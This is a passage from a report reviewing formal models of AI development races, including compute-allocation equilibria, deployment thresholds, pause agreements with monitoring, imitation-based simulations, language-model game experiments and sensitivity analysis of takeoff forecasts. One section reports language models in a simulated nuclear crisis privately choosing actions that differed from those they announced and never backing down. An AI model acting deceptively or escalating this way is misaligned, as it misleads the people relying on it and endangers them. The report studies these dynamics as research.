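For the row with three racing labs, Gan assumes that the labs use half their compute for capability research, then adjusts how much arriving early matters to them until they choose that share. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for an 18-month race to happen, and how the labs would respond if conditions changed, rather than predicting such a race.

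If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. If every lab uses 25 percent of its compute for safety instead of 5, the race speeds up and the probability is still 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limits speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

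Publishing every finding immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule does, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would raise the danger from every lab's AI. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which this model doesn't include.

Doubling the takeoff to 36 months changes the results little. The common rule then stretches it to 84 months and leaves a 4 percent risk. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, however, no prize of any size makes using half the compute an equilibrium. In a 9-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals use half their compute does better by nearly stopping or by racing at full speed. The results depend even more on how useful safety research is. If it achieves nothing, a month of delay only adds exposure, so labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following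 the common rule.

Adding labs to this model also adds compute, since each new lab brings its own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more labs. By Gan's account they also find that fragmentation shifts resources towards speed, so the direction doesn't depend on new labs bringing new chips. (Both models assume that labs calculate their best response. Evolutionary race models have them copy successful competitors instead.)

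### The suicide region

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can continue forever when risk is low, but a high enough risk rules this out. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large danger does not stop a race by itself. The paper treats the decision to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a *real option*, meaning a right to make an irreversible investment now or later. Uncertainty normally makes it worth waiting to learn more, but the fear that a rival will deploy first reduces the value of waiting.

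The value of the AGI, V, follows a random process with drift:

dV = μV dt + σV dZ

In this equation μ is the average growth rate and no longer the range of capabilities, σ measures how widely V fluctuates, and dZ is a random shock. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, both players lose D. The leader gets a share 1 − S of the value and the follower gets S:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

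Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). If I is 1, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, the players deploy once V reaches 1.25, whether D is 100 or 1,000. For the leader to expect a net gain from deploying, V would have to reach about 26 if D is 100 and about 251 if D is 1,000. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold and this break-even point the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because only the break-even point rises.

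A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's is in an even worse position. If D is 100 and the player believes its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 75 percent, leading is worth an extra 5. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AGI of no value.

Tan states that the qualitative findings don't depend on the random process, because neither threshold contains μ or σ. This is correct for the existence of the region, but the danger at the moment of deployment does depend on how fast V grows. Safety improves with research time τ according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), and faster growth brings V to the threshold sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. The table assumes steady growth without randomness and uses invented numbers, with V and I both starting at 1 and λ equal to 0.1 a year.

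| Growth rate of V per year | Time until deployment | Probability that the AGI is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6 years | 38% |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 50% |
| 50% | 2.8 years | 75% |
| 100% | 1.8 years | 84% |

The players deploy inside the suicide region in all four rows, as Tan predicts, but the probability of catastrophe more than doubles from the first row to the last. The growth assumption strongly affects how much harm they do by deploying too early, but not whether they do so.

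The comparison leaves out the option of neither player deploying, and growth matters there too. With V at 10 and D at 100, leading is worth −13 and following is worth −20, so a player who is sure that the rival is about to deploy should go first. But if the rival is willing to wait, waiting is worth at least zero, so both players holding back can also be an equilibrium. How attractive that equilibrium is depends on the later values of V and π. Tan leaves the best timing and how much players lose by waiting to future research.

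Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach this more hopeful result in a model that Tan discusses, finding that mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes players who haven't started racing, whereas in the suicide region the race is already under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. So the two models differ mainly in what each side expects the other to do. If players keep racing because they expect each other to, changing that expectation could stop the race without changing the payoffs.

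Tan's own two proposals change the payoffs. In the first, the leader posts collateral of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, and forfeits it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but even a smaller amount would raise the threshold. The second is to share the prize, and in the example with D at 100, the follower would need a guaranteed share of about 49 percent.

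### How quickly a follower catches up

The race between countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, in which it picks up what the leader has already discovered:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed a and the gap is G, catching up takes

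ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

If the leader pauses, a follower that is six months behind and owes 80 percent of its progress to diffusion of the leader's discoveries needs about 12 months to catch up. A follower that made all its progress independently would need six. The leader can therefore pause for longer when the follower relies heavily on its discoveries. Gan estimates that diffusion initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share, and Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgments about the lead and the catch-up time.

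A policy that reduces risk for a country on its own can increase it when a follower keeps racing. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the total probability, including the follower's AI, from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level.

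When both countries pause for two years and continue their safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 7 percent if the danger ends with the first completed takeoff, but only to 79 percent if the follower also completes its takeoff.

### An agreement that runs out of time

Compute keeps growing during a pause in capability research. In the example, it doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumes research later in the pause has more compute to use. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

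Whether the agreement survives depends on four payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. If inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its research and both get 1.0. To make cheating unattractive, the chance p of timely discovery has to satisfy

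p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires a p of at least 32 percent. The less time there is to discover a breakout, the more monitoring this takes. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and it won't pay more than that for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Is cooperation worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
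| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile until at least month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin.

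Faster growth in compute shortens the agreement considerably. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts until month 10.9. A 36-month takeoff hardly changes the end date, moving it to month 19.1, partly because Gan recalibrates the follower so that it still needs 12 months to catch up at the start. The test shows that the length of the takeoff matters little for a given catch-up time, but it doesn't show whether a faster takeoff would change the catch-up time.

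Closer rivals have less time to cooperate. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. Cheaper monitoring would matter most in this case, because halving the cost lowers the minimum catch-up time for an agreement to 3.45 months. Gan estimates that the countries could also make cooperation safer and extend it to month 25.5 by verifying that both do the same safety research.

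The dates depend heavily on the payoffs, which Gan chose for illustration. These payoffs imply a much milder danger than the 80 percent risk from racing in the same paper. With that risk in the game, a country would at first rather keep waiting than restart a deadly race, so its threat to respond isn't credible. Cooperation then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable. If the full-speed risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, countries gain less from cooperating, and the agreement collapses almost immediately.

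The example also assumes that any temporary lead is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The agreement would be more stable if governments cared only about who finishes first.

### The case for racing

Some people think a country should try to win the race to AGI instead of slowing it down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view before criticising it. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon, that the first country to control it will be powerful enough to dominate all others, that national security depends on who gets that power, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. They add that earlier AGI brings earlier benefits, and that safety researchers need advanced models to study. The possibility of an intelligence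 explosion strengthens the case, because a small lead could quickly become a large one.

Applying the earlier growth equation to two countries shows how much depends on this last point. The countries follow the same path six months apart, and the leader's efficiency initially grows at a rate of threefold a year. The leader starts out 1.7 to 1.8 times as efficient as the follower. By the time the leader's efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is 16 times the follower's if the total elasticity E is 1.3, 1.7 times if E is 1, and 1.07 times if E is 0.7. Racing for a decisive lead makes much more sense if E is 1.3 than if it is 0.7.

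That calculation leaves out diffusion, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could keep such an advantage. Rivals might steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They also point out that a country needs to control its AI to dominate anyone with it, and that the intelligence explosion assumed to give it such a large advantage also makes losing control more likely.

They accept that safety researchers may need advanced models. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before the next replaces it. Alignment also wouldn't prevent misuse or a preventive war, and laws and treaties can't speed up as easily as software.

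To summarise the disagreement, they use a payoff table for each country. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Case for racing | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the second, it is better only if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race if its own choice had no effect on the rival.

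The argument therefore relies on that effect. Let p be the chance that the rival races if this country does, and q the chance that it races if this country holds back. Taking the numbers literally, racing is worth 3 − 2p and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better if q is less than two thirds of p. For example, if the rival is 90 percent likely to race when this country does, holding back must reduce that chance to below 60 percent. Cooperation could also make mutual restraint more valuable. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 3, holding back would be better whenever the rival was less than 50 percent likely to race, even if this country's choice had no influence on the rival.

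Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no real race to AGI is under way and that starting one could provoke the rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still think that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also quote President Trump's September 2026 claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that American policy has moved closer to the view they oppose. A Chinese government that takes such statements seriously has more reason to race, so the assumption that a rival will race could become true because people act on it.

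Countries could also threaten to sabotage or attack any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could also lead to war. They doubt that it could last, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build the most advanced AI without huge data centres, leaving rivals with no obvious target. They prefer agreements with verification and strong penalties, but acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for penalties that would be strong enough.

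## Simulating populations of interacting agents

The race models so far assume that every company or country works out its best response to its rivals. In an agent-based model, each firm can instead follow a simple rule, such as copying a more successful competitor.

Simulating separate agents is worth the extra effort when the actors differ in ways that are lost in an average, when they learn by imitation, or when each interacts with only some of the others. It also helps when a game has several equilibria and it is unclear from theory which one the players will reach. If none of this applies, solving an equation usually gives the same answer with less work.

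### How a simulation runs

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulate populations of 100 to about 1,000 AI developers. Their procedure is typical:

1. Place the developers on a network and give each one a strategy at random, either always safe or always unsafe.
2. Let every developer race against each of its neighbours and add up its payoffs.
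3. Pick a developer and one of its neighbours at random. The developer may then copy the neighbour's strategy.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the share of unsafe developers settles down, then start again with a new random population and average the results.

If the developer earns f_A and the neighbour earns f_B, the probability of copying is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. At a β of zero, developers copy at random. At a high β, they nearly always copy a neighbour who earns more and almost never one who earns less. The order of moves can matter in simulations like this, so Cimpeanu and colleagues also let all developers update at once, with similar results.

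### A race in which firms copy success

The race itself comes from an earlier model. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues let two firms compete for a prize B that takes W rounds of safe development to reach. An unsafe firm works s times as fast and needs only W/s rounds. It takes the whole prize from a safe rival, while equally fast firms share it. With probability p, a disaster wipes out the unsafe firm's gains. (Disaster here means a setback for the firm, which is much milder than an irreversible loss of control over AI.)

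Firms also earn a little in each round, but this hardly matters if the prize is large and close. Measured in units of B/W, the average payoffs per round are then:

- 1/2 for each of two safe firms
- 0 for a safe firm and (1 − p)s for its unsafe rival
- (1 − p)s/2 for each of two unsafe firms

All firms do better if everyone is safe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

To see which strategy spreads, suppose half the firms are safe and each firm is equally likely to meet either kind. Safe firms earn 1/4 on average, and unsafe firms earn 3(1 − p)s/4. Safe firms earn more, and therefore attract more imitators, only if

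p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Between these two limits, every firm would be better off if all developed AI safely, but unsafe development spreads anyway. The range is 33 to 78 percent at an s of 1.5 and 67 to 89 percent at an s of 3.

The table shows what happens at an s of 1.5 when B/W is 100.

| Disaster probability | Each firm's payoff if all are safe | Each firm's payoff if all are unsafe | Safe firm in a half-and-half population | Unsafe firm in a half-and-half population |
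|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 25 | 90 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 70% | 50 | 22.5 | 25 | 33.8 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 25 | 11.3 |

At 60 percent, an average unsafe firm in the mixed population earns 20 more than an average safe one. With the β of 0.1 that Han and colleagues use, a safe firm that compares itself with such a rival has an 88 percent chance of switching, while an unsafe firm making the opposite comparison has a 12 percent chance.

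In the 70 percent row, all firms being safe and all firms being unsafe are both equilibria, because no firm gains by switching alone. A firm that turns unsafe when the rest are safe gets 45 instead of 50, and one that turns safe when the rest are unsafe gets nothing. Imitation helps predict which equilibrium the population reaches. Safety spreads only if more than 82 percent of firms are already safe, so a population that starts out mixed will probably end up unsafe.

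Han and colleagues also include firms that start by developing safely and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race these firms don't change either limit, because one round of unsafe development gives the rival a winning lead.

### What moves the dangerous range

More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams and s = 1.5, the range widens from 33–78 percent to 33–94 percent because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

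The lower limit depends on Han and colleagues' choice to average payoffs over time, which makes a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time count for one and a half times as much. This makes sense if firms can move straight on to another race. If there is only one race and finishing early has no value in itself, we should count the prize once. Safety is then better for all firms whenever p is above zero, unsafe firms spread until p reaches 67 percent, and neither limit depends on s.

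"Better for all" also refers only to the developers. Suppose a disaster causes outsiders losses worth ten times the prize. With the same averaging over time as before, the lower limit at an s of 1.5 falls from 33 to 3 percent. The upper limit stays at 78 percent, because firms that copy profitable rivals ignore losses to outsiders. If the disaster were a catastrophe as this report defines it, the model's zone of harmless risk-taking would almost disappear.

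Growth assumptions matter mainly because they change the length of the race, W. If skipping safety makes all research 1.5 times as fast, an unsafe firm finishes in two thirds of the time whether progress accelerates or fades, so s stays the same while W can change a lot. When the race is very long, income per round matters more than winning, and firms that copy their rival's last move do well. Han and colleagues find that developers can then be more cautious than is good for them, so a regulator might want to encourage risk-taking.

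With the paper's values for income and costs, and no monitoring of unsafe firms, this reversal happens at about 9,000 rounds. In the earlier example, a thousandfold gain in efficiency took 2.7 years at a total elasticity E of 1.3 and 21 years at an E of 0.7. If the faster race lasts 2,000 rounds, the slower one lasts nearly 16,000. Firms are too reckless in the faster race when p is between 39 and 64 percent, but too cautious in the slower one when p is between 39 and 47 percent. Whether policy should restrain or encourage risk-taking therefore depends on the growth assumption where these ranges overlap, although encouraging a 40 percent risk makes sense only if the firm taking it bears the whole loss.

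### Networks, incentives and regulators

In the models so far, any developer can compete with any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues first put developers on a grid, where each competes only with its four nearest neighbours, and the results barely change. They then use scale-free networks, in which most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many. On these networks, unsafe development becomes less common across most of the range in which it would otherwise spread, though some regulation is still needed.

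Hubs are so influential partly because they take part in more races and add up the payoffs from all of them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results are roughly the same as on the grid. So unequal connections reduce unsafe development only if being well connected also makes a firm richer.

They also make the best-connected developers permanently safe. In a long race, a single safe developer at the largest hub, 0.1 percent of the population, is usually enough to make everyone else safe. Short races need more safe developers. This is encouraging for a regulator who can reach only a few companies, but the effect can also suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the developers. The network also may not describe the frontier of AI, where a handful of large companies compete directly.

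Regulators can also change the payoffs. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) adds rewards and sanctions to the race model. In the table's 60 percent case, a fine of just over 20 per round would make safety spread. A reward of the same size for safe firms would work equally well, because imitation depends only on the difference in payoffs. Once all firms comply, none of them pays the fine, but the regulator has to keep paying the reward. At a disaster probability of 20 percent, the fine would have to exceed 65, and it would leave firms earning 50 instead of 60.

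Other models treat the regulator as an agent with its own interests. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) uses a game between users, developers and regulators. A regulator earns 4 when users adopt AI, and enforcing the rules costs it either 0.5 or 5, depending on the setting. At the lower cost, if users adopt AI regardless and developers comply, a lenient regulator earns 4 and one that enforces the rules earns 3.5. If users trust only regulators that enforce the rules, leniency earns nothing and enforcement still earns 3.5. At the higher cost, a regulator that enforces the rules loses 1 even when users trust it, so it needs some other reward to enforce them.

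Users can't make their trust conditional without information. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) therefore adds a fourth group, commentators who can investigate developers. Their investigations may act as soft regulation if commentators have enough reason to do them well.

### People and language models in the same race

Imitation rules are guesses about behaviour that experiments can test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han (2026) paired up online participants for a version of the race with an s of 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who is ahead wins 100 but may lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

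An evolutionary model of this game predicts unsafe choices 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. Participants in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) didn't follow this pattern, and the planned comparison between 60 and 90 percent risk showed no clear difference. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, or when they were falling behind. The model describes a population after a long period of imitation, so one short race doesn't refute it, but the experiment is a reason not to expect real developers to change course sharply at 78 percent risk.

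Pham and colleagues then had seven language models play the same game, with 60 player records for each model, and compared them with 340 human records. Over the first five rounds, the average share of unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

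The models differ from people more than the averages show. When Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, human records appeared in all eleven, while nearly all the records from the two Claude models fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half its records fitted none of the patterns.

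A simulation with 1,000 copies of one language model may contain far less variety than a much smaller group of people. More runs would measure that model's behaviour more precisely but wouldn't make it more representative.

Prompts can matter even more than the choice of model. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six personas, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-taking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, risk attitudes measured before the game had almost no relation to how they played. A risk persona seems to work as an instruction about what to choose, so it is a poor way to simulate a cautious or reckless executive.

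The players also may not understand the game. In a separate audit, Pham and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. In another test, they presented the same game through eight different stories, with neutral letters in place of "safe" and "unsafe". When one letter stood for "safe", six changes of story altered the choices, but when the letters were swapped, none did. The test had design flaws, which Pham and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show how large the effect is. The audit also doesn't measure how well the larger models understand the race.

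Races with three to five players are a first test of the prediction that more competitors mean more danger. Across 180 races, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time with three, four and five players. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, so this is weak evidence against the prediction.

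### Regulation and crisis games

The results from regulation games depend just as much on the model. Buscemi and colleagues had copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large play all three roles, with the same payoffs for both models. In one-round games, making trust conditional on the regulator's reputation moved GPT-4o towards trust and compliance, but moved Mistral Large towards distrust, unsafe development and lenient regulation. Over ten rounds, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among the Mistral Large agents dipped and then recovered.

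Buscemi and colleagues suggest that training data may have made the agents pessimistic about regulation. That is possible, but the two models gave opposite results, which makes it hard to draw any lesson about real regulators. Both models are also old, so the specific results may not carry over to newer ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested language models in a simulated nuclear crisis instead of an AI race. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw.

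Adding a deadline largely reversed the results. Without one, Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all its games. With one, Claude Sonnet 4 won a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. Each figure comes from eight games or fewer, so the exact percentages mean little, but a reversal this large is a good reason to test more than one scenario. The effect of deadlines may be especially relevant to a fast takeoff, which would put governments under severe time pressure.

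Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, where language models acted significantly more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Researchers who use such models to estimate how likely real governments are to escalate could therefore overstate the danger, unless they have first compared the models with people in the same game.

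### Human role-play

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the future of AI. Researchers first turned it into a tabletop game in 2019 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) draws lessons from the first 30 events. The game's designers hoped to identify important decisions, find gaps in research and teach participants about AI strategy.

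Games with human players can help modellers find what a model has left out. A player in a facilitated game can offer a deal or make a threat that the designers never considered, which a simulated agent limited to choosing "safe" or "unsafe" cannot do. A modeller could then add that option to a simulation and see how much it changes the results.

These games are much less useful for estimating probabilities. Thirty events are few compared with the 768 races in one of Pham and colleagues' prompt tests, and every event has different participants. The game has also changed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes an online version developed during the pandemic and a new system for choosing policies, added in 2023. Its lessons come from experienced facilitators' reflections, so they depend partly on what those people noticed and thought important.

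### What agents add and what they cost

Han and colleagues' two formulas give the main result for a population in which everyone can meet everyone. Simulating separate agents becomes useful when a few firms have most of the connections, or when one of them refuses to copy the others, because no simple formula covers those cases.

Equations that track the size of whole groups can also be used to study populations, so simulating individual agents is not always necessary. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* (2026) models populations of cooperative and uncooperative AIs, and small changes in its assumed rates make the difference between good and bad outcomes.

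Models with separate agents have many free parameters. For two firms and a large prize, the limits of the dangerous range depend only on s, but Cimpeanu and colleagues list 11 parameters, including the population size, the number of links and the strength of imitation. They hold six of them at a single value. Trying five values of each parameter would require about 49 million combinations, each run repeatedly. The modeller also has to choose a type of network, a copying rule and a way of adding up payoffs. The last choice can matter a lot, since dividing payoffs by the number of links removed most of the benefit of hubs.

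Cimpeanu and colleagues start with the fully connected population, where they can check the simulation against the formulas. They then change the network but not the race, so any difference in the result must come from the network. This kind of check is harder with language-model agents, because replacing one model with another changes many aspects of behaviour at once, and the modeller can't reverse those changes one at a time.

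## Finding which assumptions drive the result

The simplest form of sensitivity analysis is to change one part of a model at a time, as Cimpeanu and colleagues did with their network. A full analysis has four steps: varying one input, varying all the inputs together, finding the value at which the conclusion reverses, and changing the equations.

The thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency is a small enough example to work through with all four. All of the danger here is step hazard, at 0.2 per unit of log efficiency. The two uncertain inputs are the total elasticity, E, and the yearly growth in safety knowledge, s. The cumulative hazard, H, comes from the same integral as before, with s replacing the 0.2 in the exponent. If E is 1 and s is 0.4, H is 0.2 × (1.10/0.4) × (1 − e^(−0.4 × 6.3)), or about 0.505, which gives a probability of 40 percent.

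| Probability of catastrophe | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.7 | 54% | 42% | 29% |
| E = 1 | 64% | 54% | 40% |
| E = 1.3 | 69% | 63% | 51% |

### From one input to both

From the middle cell, changing only E moves the probability between 42 and 63 percent, and changing only s moves it between 40 and 64 percent. Over the ranges of E and s used here, the two inputs affect the probability about equally.

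This method covers only five of the nine cells, and it misses both the lowest probability (29 percent) and the highest (69 percent). It also doesn't show that safety research helps less when growth is fast. Quadrupling s lowers the probability by 25 percentage points if E is 0.7 but by only about 18 if E is 1.3, because knowledge has less time to build up.

Varying one input at a time is still common. Of the 18 economics and finance papers reviewed in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), eight varied one input at a time and five did a global analysis, which varies the inputs together. Sixteen of the 18 used nonlinear models, where the effect of one input usually depends on the others.

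The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Trying a low and a high value of each, one at a time, takes 67 runs, including one with every parameter at its central value. Trying every combination of low, central and high values would take more than five quadrillion runs, so modellers run a random sample of combinations and use statistics to estimate how much each parameter contributed to the result.

The usual statistic is a *variance-based index*, the share of the output's variance that comes from one input. The table is enough to calculate it, if we treat the nine cells as equally likely:

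1. Averaging each row gives 42, 53 and 61 percent. These averages differ only because of E, and their variance is 60 (in squared percentage points).
2. Averaging each column gives 62, 53 and 40 percent. These differ only because of s, and their variance is 84.
3. The variance of all nine cells is 146.

The index for E is 60/146, or 41 percent, and the index for s is 57 percent. The interaction between them accounts for the remaining 2 percent of the variance. That share is small, but a government deciding whether to fund safety research would still care whether the research yields 25 points or 18.

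These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If we were confident that s is no higher than 0.2, we would drop the last column, and the index for E would rise to 69 percent. If we were instead confident that growth won't fade, we would drop the first row, and the index for E would fall to 18 percent. The equations are the same in all three cases, so an index reflects both an input's effect and the modeller's uncertainty about that input. Saying that one input "matters most" means little without giving the ranges.

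An easy precaution is to repeat the analysis with a different range for the most disputed input. Epoch AI did this for Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, running one Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples and another with more aggressive assumptions about how much computing power full automation requires.

### Where the conclusion reverses

Finding the value of an assumption at which the conclusion reverses avoids some of the argument about what range to test. For example, the conclusion that catastrophe is more likely than not holds as long as H is above ln 2, or about 0.69, so we can solve for the value of s at which H falls to ln 2.

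| | Safety knowledge needed per year | Time in which research must halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| E = 0.7 | 0.13 | 5.3 years |
| E = 1 | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| E = 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.6 years |

This method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each value is. A reader who thinks safety researchers could halve the danger of further progress every two years can see that this would be enough in the first two cases but not the third. The method is harder to use with many uncertain inputs, because a conclusion may hold when any one of them changes but reverse when several change slightly.

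### Changing the equations

In the table, safety knowledge grows by the same amount each year, however capable AI becomes. But AI might speed up safety research as much as it speeds up capability research. To represent this, we can let safety knowledge grow with log efficiency rather than with time, at a rate that leaves the E = 1 row unchanged.

All three rows then show 64, 54 and 40 percent, because faster growth leaves less time for safety research but speeds it up by exactly as much. The index for E drops from 41 percent to zero, which sampling from the original equations could not have shown. I wouldn't assume that safety research keeps pace exactly, since some of it involves slow human judgment, but the truth could easily lie between the two versions.

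Gan similarly compares policies under ten versions of how safety research works. Setting minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe in every version, by 15 to 71 percentage points. A ceiling on monthly hazard can lower it by 74 points but can also raise it by 24. Rules that move compute into safety research early hold up best across the versions, unlike rules that mostly cause delay late in the takeoff.

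### The sensitivity analysis of the AI Futures Model

Different outputs of the AI Futures Model depend most on different inputs. The date of the Automated Coder depends most on how much easier or harder each doubling of METR's time horizon is than the last. Kwa, in the simpler model published by METR, notes that this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The date also depends heavily on the current doubling time and the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

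These inputs interact. Assuming a constant doubling time delays the Automated Coder in Kokotajlo's forecast to 2034, but only to 2030 if each doubling takes about four months, as in the more recent trend. In the AI Futures Project's announcement of the model, Kokotajlo says that assuming a constant doubling time also changes how he interprets a horizon, so he might choose a different requirement for the Automated Coder.

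The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Several other inputs could stretch this period beyond six and a half years. One is how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, which ranks highly mostly because the developers are so unsure of it that their 90 percent range spans a factor of 100.

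Kwa's own model has only eight parameters and leaves out time horizons. Its date for automating 99 percent of AI research depends mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β) and how large an efficiency gain is needed to automate more of the work. Kwa assumes that going from 50 to 73 percent automation requires a gain of between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. The median date reaches 2036 only if this gain is above about 37-fold. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is still 2034. The division of research between labour and compute makes little difference because both grow quickly.

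Kwa removed time horizons because he thinks they are too poorly defined to determine how the trend curves, and he expects direct estimates of how much AI speeds up work to be more precise. I'm not sure they are much more precise yet, because reported speed-ups range from 1.4-fold in METR's survey to fourfold among Anthropic's staff. Kwa also concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification, but his simplified version changes several equations at once. Some changes delay automation, such as never letting AI do all of the work, while another brings it forward by letting compute replace labour more easily. The two models' similar results show that these changes roughly cancel out, but each could still matter a lot by itself.

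The AI Futures Project's own history is better evidence about equations. Its earlier model, published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, put a superhuman coder in January 2027 when every input was at its median. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The group breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
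| Compute for experiments added as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |

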